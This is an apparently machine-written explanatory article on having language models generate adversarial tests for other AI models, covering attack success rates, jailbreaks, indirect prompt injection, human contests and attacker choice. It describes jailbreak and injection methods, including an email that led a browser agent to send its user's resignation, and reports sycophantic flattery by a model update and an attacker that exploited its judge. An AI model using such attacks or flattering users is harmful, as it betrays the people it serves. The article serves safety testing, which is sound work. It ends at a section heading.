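# Using generative models to produce adversarial test inputs for AI models

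## What it means for one model to write the tests for another

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it for AI as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour and ways to misuse the system. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 129 papers in *Against The Achilles' Heel*. They distinguish red teaming from hacking because it is a controlled process, typically run by the model's developers, and its findings inform repairs.

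A test for a language model can be as simple as a piece of text. For years people wrote these texts by hand, but since 2022 researchers have increasingly used another language model to write them. The target is the model or system under test, the attacker is the generative model that writes the adversarial inputs, and the judge decides whether an attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Some papers call the attacker a "red LM" or "auditor" and the target a "victim" or "defender". One model can fill two of these roles at once.

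### One cycle with a dummy password

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an assistant can keep a secret. A tester puts a made-up password in the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation) and adds an order not to reveal it. The attacker model receives the goal and a short description of the assistant, but not the password. It writes a message to the target, perhaps one that presents the request as a routine check. The judge, here a few lines of code, searches the target's reply for the password and returns 1 if it is there and 0 if it isn't. In many set-ups, the attacker then receives the reply and uses it to write another message.

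One attempt gives a single yes or no, so the tester repeats the cycle. Say there are twenty versions of the assistant, each with its own password, and the attacker may send five messages to each. That makes 100 attempts. If the judge returns 1 for twelve attempts, spread across six of the twenty passwords, the attack success rate (ASR) is 12% of attempts or 30% of goals. A paper could correctly report either figure as its ASR.

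Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the cycle in symbols in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An attack turns a base prompt P, the plain request before any rewriting, into a prompt P′. The target L produces a reply R = L(P′), and the judge computes J(R; P), which is 1 or 0. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of J over attempts. The judge scores the reply against P. This matters because a target can answer P′ without providing what was requested in P.

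*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes one closely related test, an online game in which people wrote the attacks. Each player wrote a defence meant to make GPT-3.5 Turbo print "access granted" only on receiving a secret code, and other players tried to get past it. The game produced 126,808 attacks. One of the benchmarks the team built from them checks whether the reply contains the exact code. The paper notes that this check misses replies that give the code in an equivalent form or hint at it broadly enough for a reader to reconstruct it. On a small set of examples assembled to study such leaks, GPT-4 as judge reached 97% precision (the share of flagged replies that really were leaks) and 84% recall (the share of real leaks that it flagged).

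*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) handles hints differently in its Gandalf game. The attacker sends one message, reads one reply and must then guess the password, so a good enough hint lets it succeed. The drawback is that the score depends partly on how well the attacker guesses.

A target could also pass all of these tests by never saying anything useful, so Toyer and colleagues report both robustness and how often the model still grants access to someone who enters the right code. The dummy-password test likewise needs to check that the target still responds usefully to ordinary requests.

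### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and threat models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a developer might train a tutoring model to withhold the answers to homework exercises. A pupil asks for the answer to exercise 4, and the model refuses. The pupil then asks for a short scene in which a teacher reads the solution aloud, and the model writes out the answer. The first request is the base prompt and the second is the jailbreak.

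Prompt injection is text or an image that makes a model follow instructions from someone not entitled to give them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case that the company's automated attacker found while testing an agent that operates a web browser for its user. The attacker placed an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its text as a command and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. NIST calls this kind of injection indirect because the attacker controls a resource that the model reads, and reserves "direct" for injections in the user's own input. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

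Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap in practice. *Tensor Trust* classifies stealing a secret code as prompt injection, while *Foundation Model Self-Play* describes jailbreaking the model that guards the password. Either label is defensible, because the attacker's message overrides the developer's instructions and also gets past the model's refusal.

More depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what it knows, what it can change and how many attempts it gets. In the password example, the attacker wants the password, knows that one exists, can change only its own messages, and has an attempt budget of five messages per password. NIST lists a wider range of attackers. An attacker may only be able to query the model, or may control documents that the model reads, part of its training data or its parameters. Its knowledge of the model may range from almost nothing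 (black-box) to the full weights (white-box). If the password attacker could plant a document in the assistant's files, that would be a different test, which the 30% figure doesn't measure. Chouldechova and colleagues add that a threat model must also specify the criteria for success and the population of goals from which the tester draws the base prompts before a rate can mean anything. They find that red teaming studies mostly omit such statements.

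### The Gopher experiment

The practice of attacking language models with language models goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind. It starts from the problem that human annotators are expensive, which limits the number and variety of tests a team can afford. The resulting gaps can lead to embarrassing failures. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse, but had to withdraw it in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Earlier attempts to automate test writing still needed human labour; one had learned to generate tests from about 50,000 manually written examples.

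The target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model prompted with a hand-written introductory text to act as a chatbot. The attacker was the same Gopher model with different prompts. As the judge, the team trained a smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter Gopher to estimate the probability that a chatbot's reply is offensive. The training data was an existing collection of conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots. The team generated the test inputs, which were opening questions for a conversation, in four ways.

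In zero-shot generation, the attacker was given only the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, and it continued the list. The team sampled until it had half a million distinct questions. The judge rated 3.7% of the target's answers offensive, which gave 18,444 failures without a person writing any of the tests.

For few-shot generation, the team put five of the earlier questions into each attacker prompt as examples, favouring questions whose replies had scored as more offensive. For supervised learning, they fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had drawn offensive replies. Reinforcement learning rewarded the attacker when the judge scored a reply as offensive, and penalised it for moving too far from the model it started as. The team tried three values for the weight of that penalty, α, with lower values allowing the attacker to change more in order to increase its reward.

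The team compared the methods with human testers using 2,598 questions from each, the number of opening questions in the human collection. Self-BLEU measures how much the questions in a set overlap in wording, so a lower value means more variety.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies (% of attempts) | Offensive questions (%) | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
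| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 2.3 | 42.3 | 70.5 |
| Few-shot | 7.7 | 7.1 | 44.3 | 66.8 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7 | 9.0 | 49.8 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7 | 19.5 | 79.3 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3 | 18.9 | 84.4 | 23.3 |
| Paid human testers | 11.7 | 35.6 | 48.5 | 69.1 |

Among the generated sets, variety falls with each increase in success rate. At α = 0.3, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible" and were variations on what the chatbot would do if no one could see it. This is mode collapse, the tendency of a trained attacker to repeat one kind of attack that works. Judging by the numbers alone, I think α = 0.4 is the more impressive result, because it roughly matched the human testers on both success rate and variety while asking far fewer offensive questions.

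The model's tests also differed from the human ones. Of the 100 phrases most indicative of an offensive reply, 37 never appeared in the human collection.

The team used the same method to find other harms by changing the prompt and the judge. A search for replies that repeated thirteen consecutive words from the training data found 1,709. A pattern-matching rule found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies to questions about them, and some were real numbers that the chatbot gave out as its own. When the attacker carried on a whole conversation with the chatbot, offensive replies became more common as the conversation went on. The attacker also produced some useless tests. When asked to list groups of people about whom the chatbot might be unfair, it included gnomes and people who like brunch. Perez and colleagues advised using such output only to find candidates for a person to review.

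Gopher dates from 2021, so its rates are weak evidence about current models. The higher figures are also less reliable because the same classifier rewarded the attacker during reinforcement learning and scored it afterwards. Some of the 42.3% may therefore reflect questions that exploited the classifier's mistakes.

Recent work still uses this loop. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the attacker receives a goal in ordinary language and the judge scores replies against a rubric for that goal. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses separate models for the attacker, defender and evaluator. *AdversaBench* (2026) notes a gradual shift from open-ended generation to fixed kinds of rewriting, which make it easier to tell why a prompt made the target fail.

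### Deciding what counts as a failure

Perez's team could borrow a definition of offensiveness from an existing dataset. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that testers often have no such definition, and that a developer who already has a reliable classifier could use it to filter the model's outputs. That objection has some force, but a filter doesn't show why the model produces offensive text. The Gopher team traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in the training data, which a developer could then delete.

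Their alternative is to sample the target's outputs, have people label them, and then train an attacker. They tried it on GPT-3, looking for false statements. Many of the samples were opinions or too vague to check, so the people labelling 20,000 statements could choose "neither" as well as "true" or "false". They also trained a comparison attacker against a classifier built from an existing set of true and false claims. That classifier marked 95% of the resulting completions as false, but the completions showed no apparent tendency to be untrue. They were mostly toxic or violent text that made no checkable claim. The attacker trained with the new labels got GPT-3 to produce political statements resembling misinformation, and its classifiers marked 74% of them as false.

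The 74% figure deserves some caution because those classifiers recognised only 44% of the plainly false sentences in a validation set. The contrast between the two attackers is better evidence than either percentage, and it shows that a tester who defines the failure badly gets an attacker that is good at producing something other than that failure.

### Three uses of generated attacks

Testers use generated attacks to find unknown failures, to measure how often a known failure occurs, and to supply training data. Each use requires something different from the attacker, so a set of attacks that suits one can be poor for another.

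When the goal is to find failures, a confirmed failure is useful however the attacker produced it. A judge that misses real failures is worse than one that raises false alarms, because the tests exist to find those failures, while false alarms only take up reviewers' time. Finding no failures is weaker evidence than finding one, because the search covers only the kinds of input that the attacker happened to write.

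Measurement is more demanding. In the Gopher experiment, the target and the judge stayed the same, but the share of offensive replies ranged from 3.7% to 42.3% depending on how the team produced the questions. Each number is the chatbot's failure rate on one population of questions, not its general failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teaming traditionally provided qualitative information about weaknesses, but that people now increasingly use it to produce numbers for ranking systems and attacks.

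Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has two tools that use model-written tests for different purposes. Petri flags worrying instances of behaviour by having an auditor model simulate many scenarios and a judge model score the transcripts. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Bloom, as Anthropic describes it, generates many scenarios for a single behaviour to estimate how often it occurs. It reports an "elicitation rate", which Anthropic defines as the proportion of test runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for the presence of the behaviour. Lowering that threshold to 6 could raise the rate without any change in the model.

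Attacks used as training data have to be varied as well as successful. A chatbot trained on thousands of questions about invisibility would mostly learn to handle questions on that topic. OpenAI continually trains its browser agent on new prompt injections found by a language model, which is itself trained by reinforcement learning, and gives priority to attacks that currently succeed. By December 2025, the company had rolled out a version of the agent trained this way to all users of the browser.

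## When to use a model, human testers or a fixed test set

Once a tester knows what the attacks are for, they decide where to get them. An attacker model or people can write them, or the tester can run a fixed test set, a stored list of attacks that every target receives unchanged.

### The case for generated attacks

A human tester has to read each reply and think of the next message, whereas an attacker model can run many conversations at once. This volume matters because failures can be rare. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet contestants found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. A team with time for only fifty attempts could easily have found no successful attacks.

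Generated attacks are usually cheaper too, though human testers can cost less than one might expect. The contest offered $40,000 in prizes and collected 8,648 successful attacks from 464 people in three weeks, which is less than $5 in prize money per success. That excludes the cost of building the scenarios and running the platform. A developer can also rerun an attacker model overnight after each change to the model being tested, but the organisers can't recruit 464 people every time.

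An attacker model can also adapt to the target, which a stored list can't do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against eight of the defences, the team used a search guided by language models. The search follows the usual cycle of attacker, target and judge, but the judge scores how close each attack came to succeeding, and a program chooses which earlier attempts the attacker sees next. The search could send the target up to 800 queries for each goal.

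The team ran this search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks while reading text that an attacker controls. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the benchmark's stored attack achieved none of its goals and the search achieved 75%. Against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection, the stored attack achieved 5% and the search 96%. Part of the difference arises because the stored attack is a single template, while the search had hundreds of tries. Even so, a developer who ran only the stored attack would have seen a perfect score for GPT-5 Mini.

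Fixed test sets also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model scored above 97% on several of OpenAI's own prompt-injection benchmarks. When nearly every target passes, a benchmark can no longer separate a strong model from a slightly stronger one, and an attacker model can write harder tests to replace it. But a fixed set gives every target the same test, so if a new version of a model scores worse, a change in the attacks can't be the reason.

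### Comparing people with automated attackers

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of records from Crucible, a public platform where people attack protected models. In many of its challenges, users try to extract a hidden string, much like the dummy password. The records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of cases and manual ones in 47.6%, where a case is one user's work on one challenge, regardless of the number of attempts.

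"Automated" here means any session that looked scripted, whether or not a language model wrote the attacks. The team first classified sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, as automated, and those with ten or fewer requests as manual. A trained classifier and two language models helped to sort the rest. If someone used both manual and automated sessions on the same challenge, the team counted the case as automated. Of the 347 automated cases, 187 were mixed in this way, and these succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated cases.

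Both groups faced the same challenges and could choose between a chat page and a programming interface, but they didn't have equal time or equal numbers of attempts. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8.0. The users probably also differed. Someone who sent three messages out of curiosity and left counts as a manual failure, while someone who wrote a script had already shown some skill and persistence. But people have more reason to write a script when a challenge is hard, which would lower the automated success rate. This also makes the solving times hard to interpret. Successful manual cases took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes, but people have little reason to automate a challenge they have already solved by hand.

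The records are good evidence that persistence works. In one session, a script first got a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table on its 614th attempt. However, the records provide only weak evidence about whether a language model writes better attacks than a person.

Nasr and colleagues made that comparison more directly. Their contest had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and it shared 29 scenarios with the language-model search. In each of those scenarios, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

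The contestants and the search had similar access, but their attempts were far from equal. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran, and the search received the target's outputs as feedback. Nobody told the contestants that a defence might be present, while the search received the confidence scores of the filters that screened for injections. The search made one run of up to 800 queries in each scenario, whereas hundreds of people could try the same scenario independently, with no common limit on their time or attempts.

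Individuals are a fairer comparison for the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search, which succeeded in 69%. The gap between the best person and the search is only about two scenarios, and people put more effort into some scenarios than others. The result therefore suggests that one run of the search performed about as well as a strong contestant, and that a large group of people performed much better than either. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would also have done better with several independent runs.

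Unequal access was a bigger problem in some earlier work. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared expert testers with six automated attacks on four defences, and the experts had a much higher success rate. But the experts could hold a conversation with the target, which few automated attacks could do at the time.

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) later tested language models as attackers on Crucible. Twelve models received the same instructions and starter code as human users, and most had ten runs at each of 70 challenges, with up to 100 steps per run. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges at least once but succeeded in only 46.9% of its runs. It therefore failed in about a quarter of its runs on those 43 challenges, so a single run of an attacker can miss a failure in the target that another run would find.

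The paper also reports that models took minutes to solve challenges that took people hours or days. On one easy challenge, people averaged 41.6 hours and the models needed about a minute. The human averages appear to include nights and weekends, because Mulla and colleagues, using a larger dataset from the same platform, timed users from their first submission to their successful one, including breaks. In that dataset, users who solved a challenge took a median of 22 minutes. The models were faster, but probably by much less than the averages suggest.

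All these comparisons used attackers from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, a model it trained specifically to attack other models, succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' contest, while people succeeded in 13%. The finding that people outperform machines therefore no longer holds for the strongest attacking models, at least on prompt injection.

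### Objections to generated attacks

Critics often say that generated attacks are repetitive. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) acknowledges that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. Nasr and colleagues saw no completely new strategy in their search, although it used different encodings, languages, formats and disguises.

Known strategies can be enough, since the same search broke most of the defences it faced. People also repeat themselves. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the largest family of near-identical attacks contained 63 entries, all from one person, and it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. There is also some evidence that models can invent attacks. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack that imitates the target's own reasoning. It may not have been new, because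 contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' study used a strategy of the same name, which had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies identified.

An attacker model may also share the target's blind spots if the two learned from similar text. If neither has seen much of a particular dialect, the attacker is unlikely to write in it, and the tester won't learn that the target handles it badly. Using several attacker models may help, and results from Dawson and colleagues partly support this. Only DeepSeek R1 solved one challenge and only Gemini 2.5 Pro solved another, but each succeeded in just one run out of ten, so luck may have played a part. On a third challenge, 99 of 444 people succeeded and none of the twelve models did. More attacker models might not have helped there, which is a good reason to keep some human testers.

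Generated prompts can also sound unlike anything a real user would write. This matters most when the tester wants to know how often a failure occurs in ordinary use. Contest entries have this weakness too. Nasr and colleagues, for example, gave more points for shorter attacks, though neither ordinary users nor criminals care about length.

The most serious objection to using a model, in practice, is that it can miss harms nobody has thought of. An attacker needs a goal and a judge needs a criterion, so someone must already have an idea of what could go wrong. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations. Outside testers found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. An attacker instructed to elicit offensive speech might have triggered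 this many times without the judge recording it.

Models can help widen the search by suggesting goals. OpenAI described using GPT-4T to list examples of illicit advice and then training an attacker to obtain each one, though the suggestions fell within a category that people had already named. Human testers also have limits in choosing goals. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 red teamers, few of whom drew on research with users to decide which harms to look for. When asked whom they were trying to protect, the interviewees gave vague and inconsistent answers.

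### How OpenAI combined outside testers with automation

Ahmad and colleagues describe a process in which people find a problem and models turn it into a repeatable test. OpenAI used this approach for DALL-E 3, its image-generation system. Outside testers first explored the system freely and found several problems, including images that could easily spread misinformation. OpenAI then used GPT-4 to write many more prompts like theirs. In DALL-E 3, a language model passes the user's request to the image generator. A classifier built on GPT-4 checked whether that language model refused each prohibited request or rewrote it enough to comply with the policy. OpenAI could then repeat the test without recruiting more testers.

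Ahmad and colleagues present automation as a way to save people's time for the work where they add the most. External testing is expensive, it exposes people to distressing material, and its findings can go out of date when the model changes. They also expect human testing to become harder as models grow more capable, because people will need more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous and will have to work harder to produce a failure.

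In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that its automated evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. It had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and their comments didn't stop the release. A team that relies on people to notice unfamiliar problems needs a way to act on a vague report before anyone has a metric for the problem.

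Of the 15 red teamers in *Organization Matters*, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but chose not to rely on the ones available. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that automation could limit the development of testers' skills, and argues that it should support human judgement. One way to do this is to let people edit the prompts that the attacking model writes. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 practitioners tried a tool that allows this. They invented characters, the tool wrote prompts from each character's point of view, and they could then revise the prompts.

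### Why human contests continue

Developers still pay for human contests. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan opened its largest competition yet in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Like Dziemian and colleagues' contest, it tests agents against indirect prompt injection. The organisers planned to release new scenarios weekly until early November. The rules require a human participant to stay in charge of each agent under test.

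Developers still have reasons to pay for human testing despite GPT-Red's results. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so other developers can't run it on their own models, and OpenAI plans to continue testing with people and outside organisations. Contests also supply new attacks for fixed test sets. Dziemian and colleagues, several of whom work at Gray Swan, selected 2,679 successful attacks from their contest as a benchmark and intend to hold further contests every quarter, because stored attacks soon become obsolete. Gray Swan now has 17 benchmarks for new models. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company draws attacks from 19 public contests and keeps the benchmark items private to keep them out of training data.

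Good testers may become scarce. In 2024, the top performer on Gray Swan's platform was a lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacks on agents require more technical preparation, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work. His company sells testing and runs the contests, so it has an interest in presenting skilled testers as scarce. But Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. Without those people, a contest could report a much lower attack success rate on the same model.

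### Choosing a mix

For training data, the main constraint is quantity. OpenAI found that exercises with human testers yield useful examples, but not in the volume and variety that training requires. A fixed set is a poor substitute. Nasr and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model on a collection of existing attacks, and their trained attacker achieved every goal against it. For the other two uses, the choice depends more on who can recognise a failure and whether the tester needs to compare results over time.

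| Use | People | Generated attacks | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown failures | Lead the search. Recruit people with varied expertise, give them open-ended instructions and follow up vague concerns. | Turn each human finding into many variants. Use several attackers and repeat the runs. | Check that old failures have not returned. |
| Measuring a known failure | Define the failure and review a sample of the judge's decisions. | Estimate how the target holds up against an adaptive attacker, with the same attempt budget for every target. | Compare versions of a model. Keep the items private and replace them when nearly every target passes. |
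| Supplying training data | Provide seed attacks and new strategies, for example from contests. | Produce most of the data, with checks on variety as well as success. | Keep it out of training and use it to test the result. |

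## Choosing the model that writes the attacks

If the assistant reveals no passwords in the dummy-password test, the ASR is 0%. The assistant may guard secrets well, or the model chosen to write the attacks may have written poor messages.

### How much the attacker matters

*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) compared four attacker models that were given the same instructions. Each attacker held ten-turn conversations with the same nine target models, trying to get them to comply with 70 harmful requests. An attacker succeeded on a request if at least one target gave an answer with the highest possible harm score. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%, so a tester who had used only Qwen3 would have thought all nine targets fairly safe.

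Qwen3 is a large model, but it still made mistakes as the attacker that had little to do with the targets. It often told the target which tactics it was about to use, and it sometimes confused its role and steered the conversation towards safe topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder fault. It usually thanked the target and stopped asking after the first harmful reply, which often kept the harm score below the maximum. A tester could spot both problems by reading a few transcripts.

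OpenAI made a similar comparison on scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when it had to write a single attack without testing it first. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. The target was always GPT-5.1, so its robustness can't explain the differences.

One way to check an attacker is to run it on a target with a known weakness, such as an older assistant that people have already tricked into revealing its password. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against a new assistant is little evidence that the new assistant is secure.

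### General ability as a predictor

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) examines whether a model's general ability predicts how well it attacks. It covers more than 600 pairs of attacker and target from many model families and sizes. The attackers used four methods that imitate human red teamers, including PAIR, in which the attacker rewrites its prompt after reading the target's reply, and Crescendo, in which it works up to the request over a conversation.

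The attackers tried to elicit the first 50 behaviours in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. A judge outside the attack loop scored the replies, so the attackers couldn't use its verdicts to improve their prompts, as the trained attacker in the Gopher experiment could.

As the measure of ability, the team used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law and psychology to physics. They report three trends:

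- An attacker's success rises almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score.
- Success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker.
- An attacker's scores on the social-science parts of the exam predict its success better than its scores on science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

With 50 goals, an ASR of 50% for any one pair has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The trends are more reliable because they draw on hundreds of pairs, but the same models appear in many of those pairs, so 600 pairs provide less evidence than 600 independent experiments would.

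The social-science result makes sense if jailbreaking is largely persuasion. Hagendorff and colleagues found flattery or attempts to build rapport in 85% of cases, but their instructions to the attackers had already suggested most of the tactics. Separating one skill from another is also difficult in these data, because models that improve in psychology usually improve in physics too.

The trend for targets is harder to interpret. Developers tend to improve safety training and capability at the same time, so a target's exam score may partly reflect the quality of its safety training. Some early Llama models didn't fit the trend. In Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment, at least one attacker succeeded on 33% of requests against Llama 3.1 70B, 34% against o4-mini, a much more capable model, and 71% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

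Newer models aren't always more robust either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three Claude models on the two families of attack used against all three. Attacks succeeded in 8.19% of attempts against Fable 5.1, the newest, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5. Three models are too few to overturn a trend across hundreds of pairs, but they show why a tester shouldn't predict a particular target's robustness from its capability alone.

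### Calculating the capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues predict the attack success rate (ASR) for a given target from the gap in ability between the attacker and the target. Subtracting one model's exam score from the other's would be misleading near the top of the scale, where a ten-point gain removes a larger share of a model's errors. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 removes a fifth of the errors, while going from 0.85 to 0.95 removes two thirds.

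The logit transformation deals with this by replacing a score p with the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale the first improvement is worth 0.41 and the second 1.21. The capability gap is the attacker's transformed score minus the target's.

An attacker that scores 0.62 has a logit of ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49, and a target that scores 0.80 has a logit of ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39, so the gap is −0.90. To convert the gap to an ASR, a tester needs to know how often an equally capable attacker succeeds against the target and how quickly success changes with the gap. For illustration, assume that an equally capable attacker succeeds on 50% of goals and that the log-odds of success rise by 1 for each unit of the gap. The weaker attacker's log-odds are then −0.90, and its ASR is 1 / (1 + e^0.90), or 29%. If the log-odds rise by 2 per unit instead, they are −1.79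 and the ASR is 14%.

| Attacker's score | Gap to a target at 0.80 | ASR with slope 1 (% of goals) | ASR with slope 2 (% of goals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | −0.90 | 29 | 14 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.88 | 0.61 | 65 | 77 |

The target is the same in every row. A developer who tested it with the first attacker might report an ASR of 14%, which would be accurate for that attacker, but someone with a better model could succeed on most of the goals. A test can also become easier to pass over time. If a developer keeps using the same attacker for several years while improving its own products, the ASR will probably fall even if the products are no harder for a current attacker to jailbreak.

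The method of attack can matter more than the model. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Mistral Small and Mistral Large as attackers on HarmBench goals, giving each five runs per goal and up to 20 queries per run. With the Crescendo method, Mistral Small succeeded on more goals than Mistral Large against all six targets. Against GPT-4o, for example, the success rates were 12.2% for Mistral Small and 6.7% for Mistral Large.

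Mistral Small reached 36.7% against GPT-4o using the team's own method, in which the attacker keeps short notes on what failed and why. Mistral Large reached at most 15.6% with the three older methods. The team had an interest in its method doing well, and both attackers date from February 2024. Still, a tester should compare candidate attackers using the method planned for the real test, since the ranking may change with the method.

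### Whether people will become ineffective testers

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that attackers whose capability stays fixed, such as people, may become ineffective against future models. This follows almost directly from their curve. If a person's score stays constant while the targets keep improving, the gap becomes more negative and the predicted ASR approaches zero.

The weak step is representing a person by one benchmark score. MMLU-Pro can predict a language model's attack success because models' exam results and skill at persuasion tend to improve together. The two are less closely linked in people. The lawyer who led Gray Swan's rankings in 2024 didn't need to know any engineering to trick a chatbot, but would have needed it to score well on MMLU-Pro. People can also become better testers by learning from one another and using models to help them.

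The forecast also concerns how often a single attacker succeeds, but a developer may face thousands of them. Dziemian and colleagues' contest showed that a large group can break a target in many scenarios even when almost every attempt fails. GPT-Red's lead over the contestants supports part of the forecast, but OpenAI adds that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed.

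A direct test would have the same people attack successive generations of models with the same limit on attempts. Until someone runs that test, the forecast is reasonable for individuals who write attacks by hand, but much less convincing for large groups or people who use an attacker model.

### Attackers that refuse the job

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write a jailbreak can look like one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that safety-trained attacker models may also refuse when the test concerns prompt injection against agents. If the tester counts a refusal as a failed attack, the attack success rate falls even though the target never received an attack.

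Counting the attacker model's refusals as failed attempts can greatly lower the attack success rate (ASR). In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA* (2026), Owiredu-Ashley found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Suppose an attacker with that refusal rate has 100 attempts at the dummy passwords. It writes 15 messages, and 5 succeed. The ASR is 5% if refusals count as failed attempts and 33% if they are left out.

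Leaving out the attacker's refusals can still skew the attack success rate (ASR). An attacker is likely to refuse the most harmful goals, which the target might well have refused too, so the remaining goals can make the target look weaker than it is. The tester should report the number of refusals next to the ASR and rerun the refused goals with another attacker.

Owiredu-Ashley instead built an attacker from Llama 3.1 70B and trained it to write attacks without refusing. The main experiment used three target models and five goals, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each combination of target and goal. The attacker still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It jailbroke Gemini on one goal and Claude Opus 4.6 on two, but Owiredu-Ashley warns that the refusals make Gemini look more resistant than it is.

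That warning is right in principle, but the refusals probably made little difference here. The paper describes them as three of Gemini's ten possible turns, but its average of 8.2 rounds over five conversations gives a total of 41 rounds. All four jailbreaks in the experiment happened in the first two rounds. With only one conversation for each pair of goal and target, the difference between one success and two could easily be due to chance.

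This attacker had another fault that lowers an ASR in the same way. In earlier 30-round trials, it gradually dropped its goal after about round 15 and began thanking the target for its insights. Counting those later rounds as attacks would have overstated how much pressure the target withstood.

Testers usually avoid refusals by using a model without refusal training. Some developers keep such models, often called "helpful-only", for internal work, and OpenAI used one as the attacker in several of its GPT-Red experiments. Outside testers rarely have access to these models, so they may have to choose between a leading commercial model that refuses part of the job and an open model that accepts all of it but is less capable than the target. Either choice can introduce error, because refusals and a less capable attacker both lower the attack success rate (ASR).

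### Using the same model, a related one or an unrelated one

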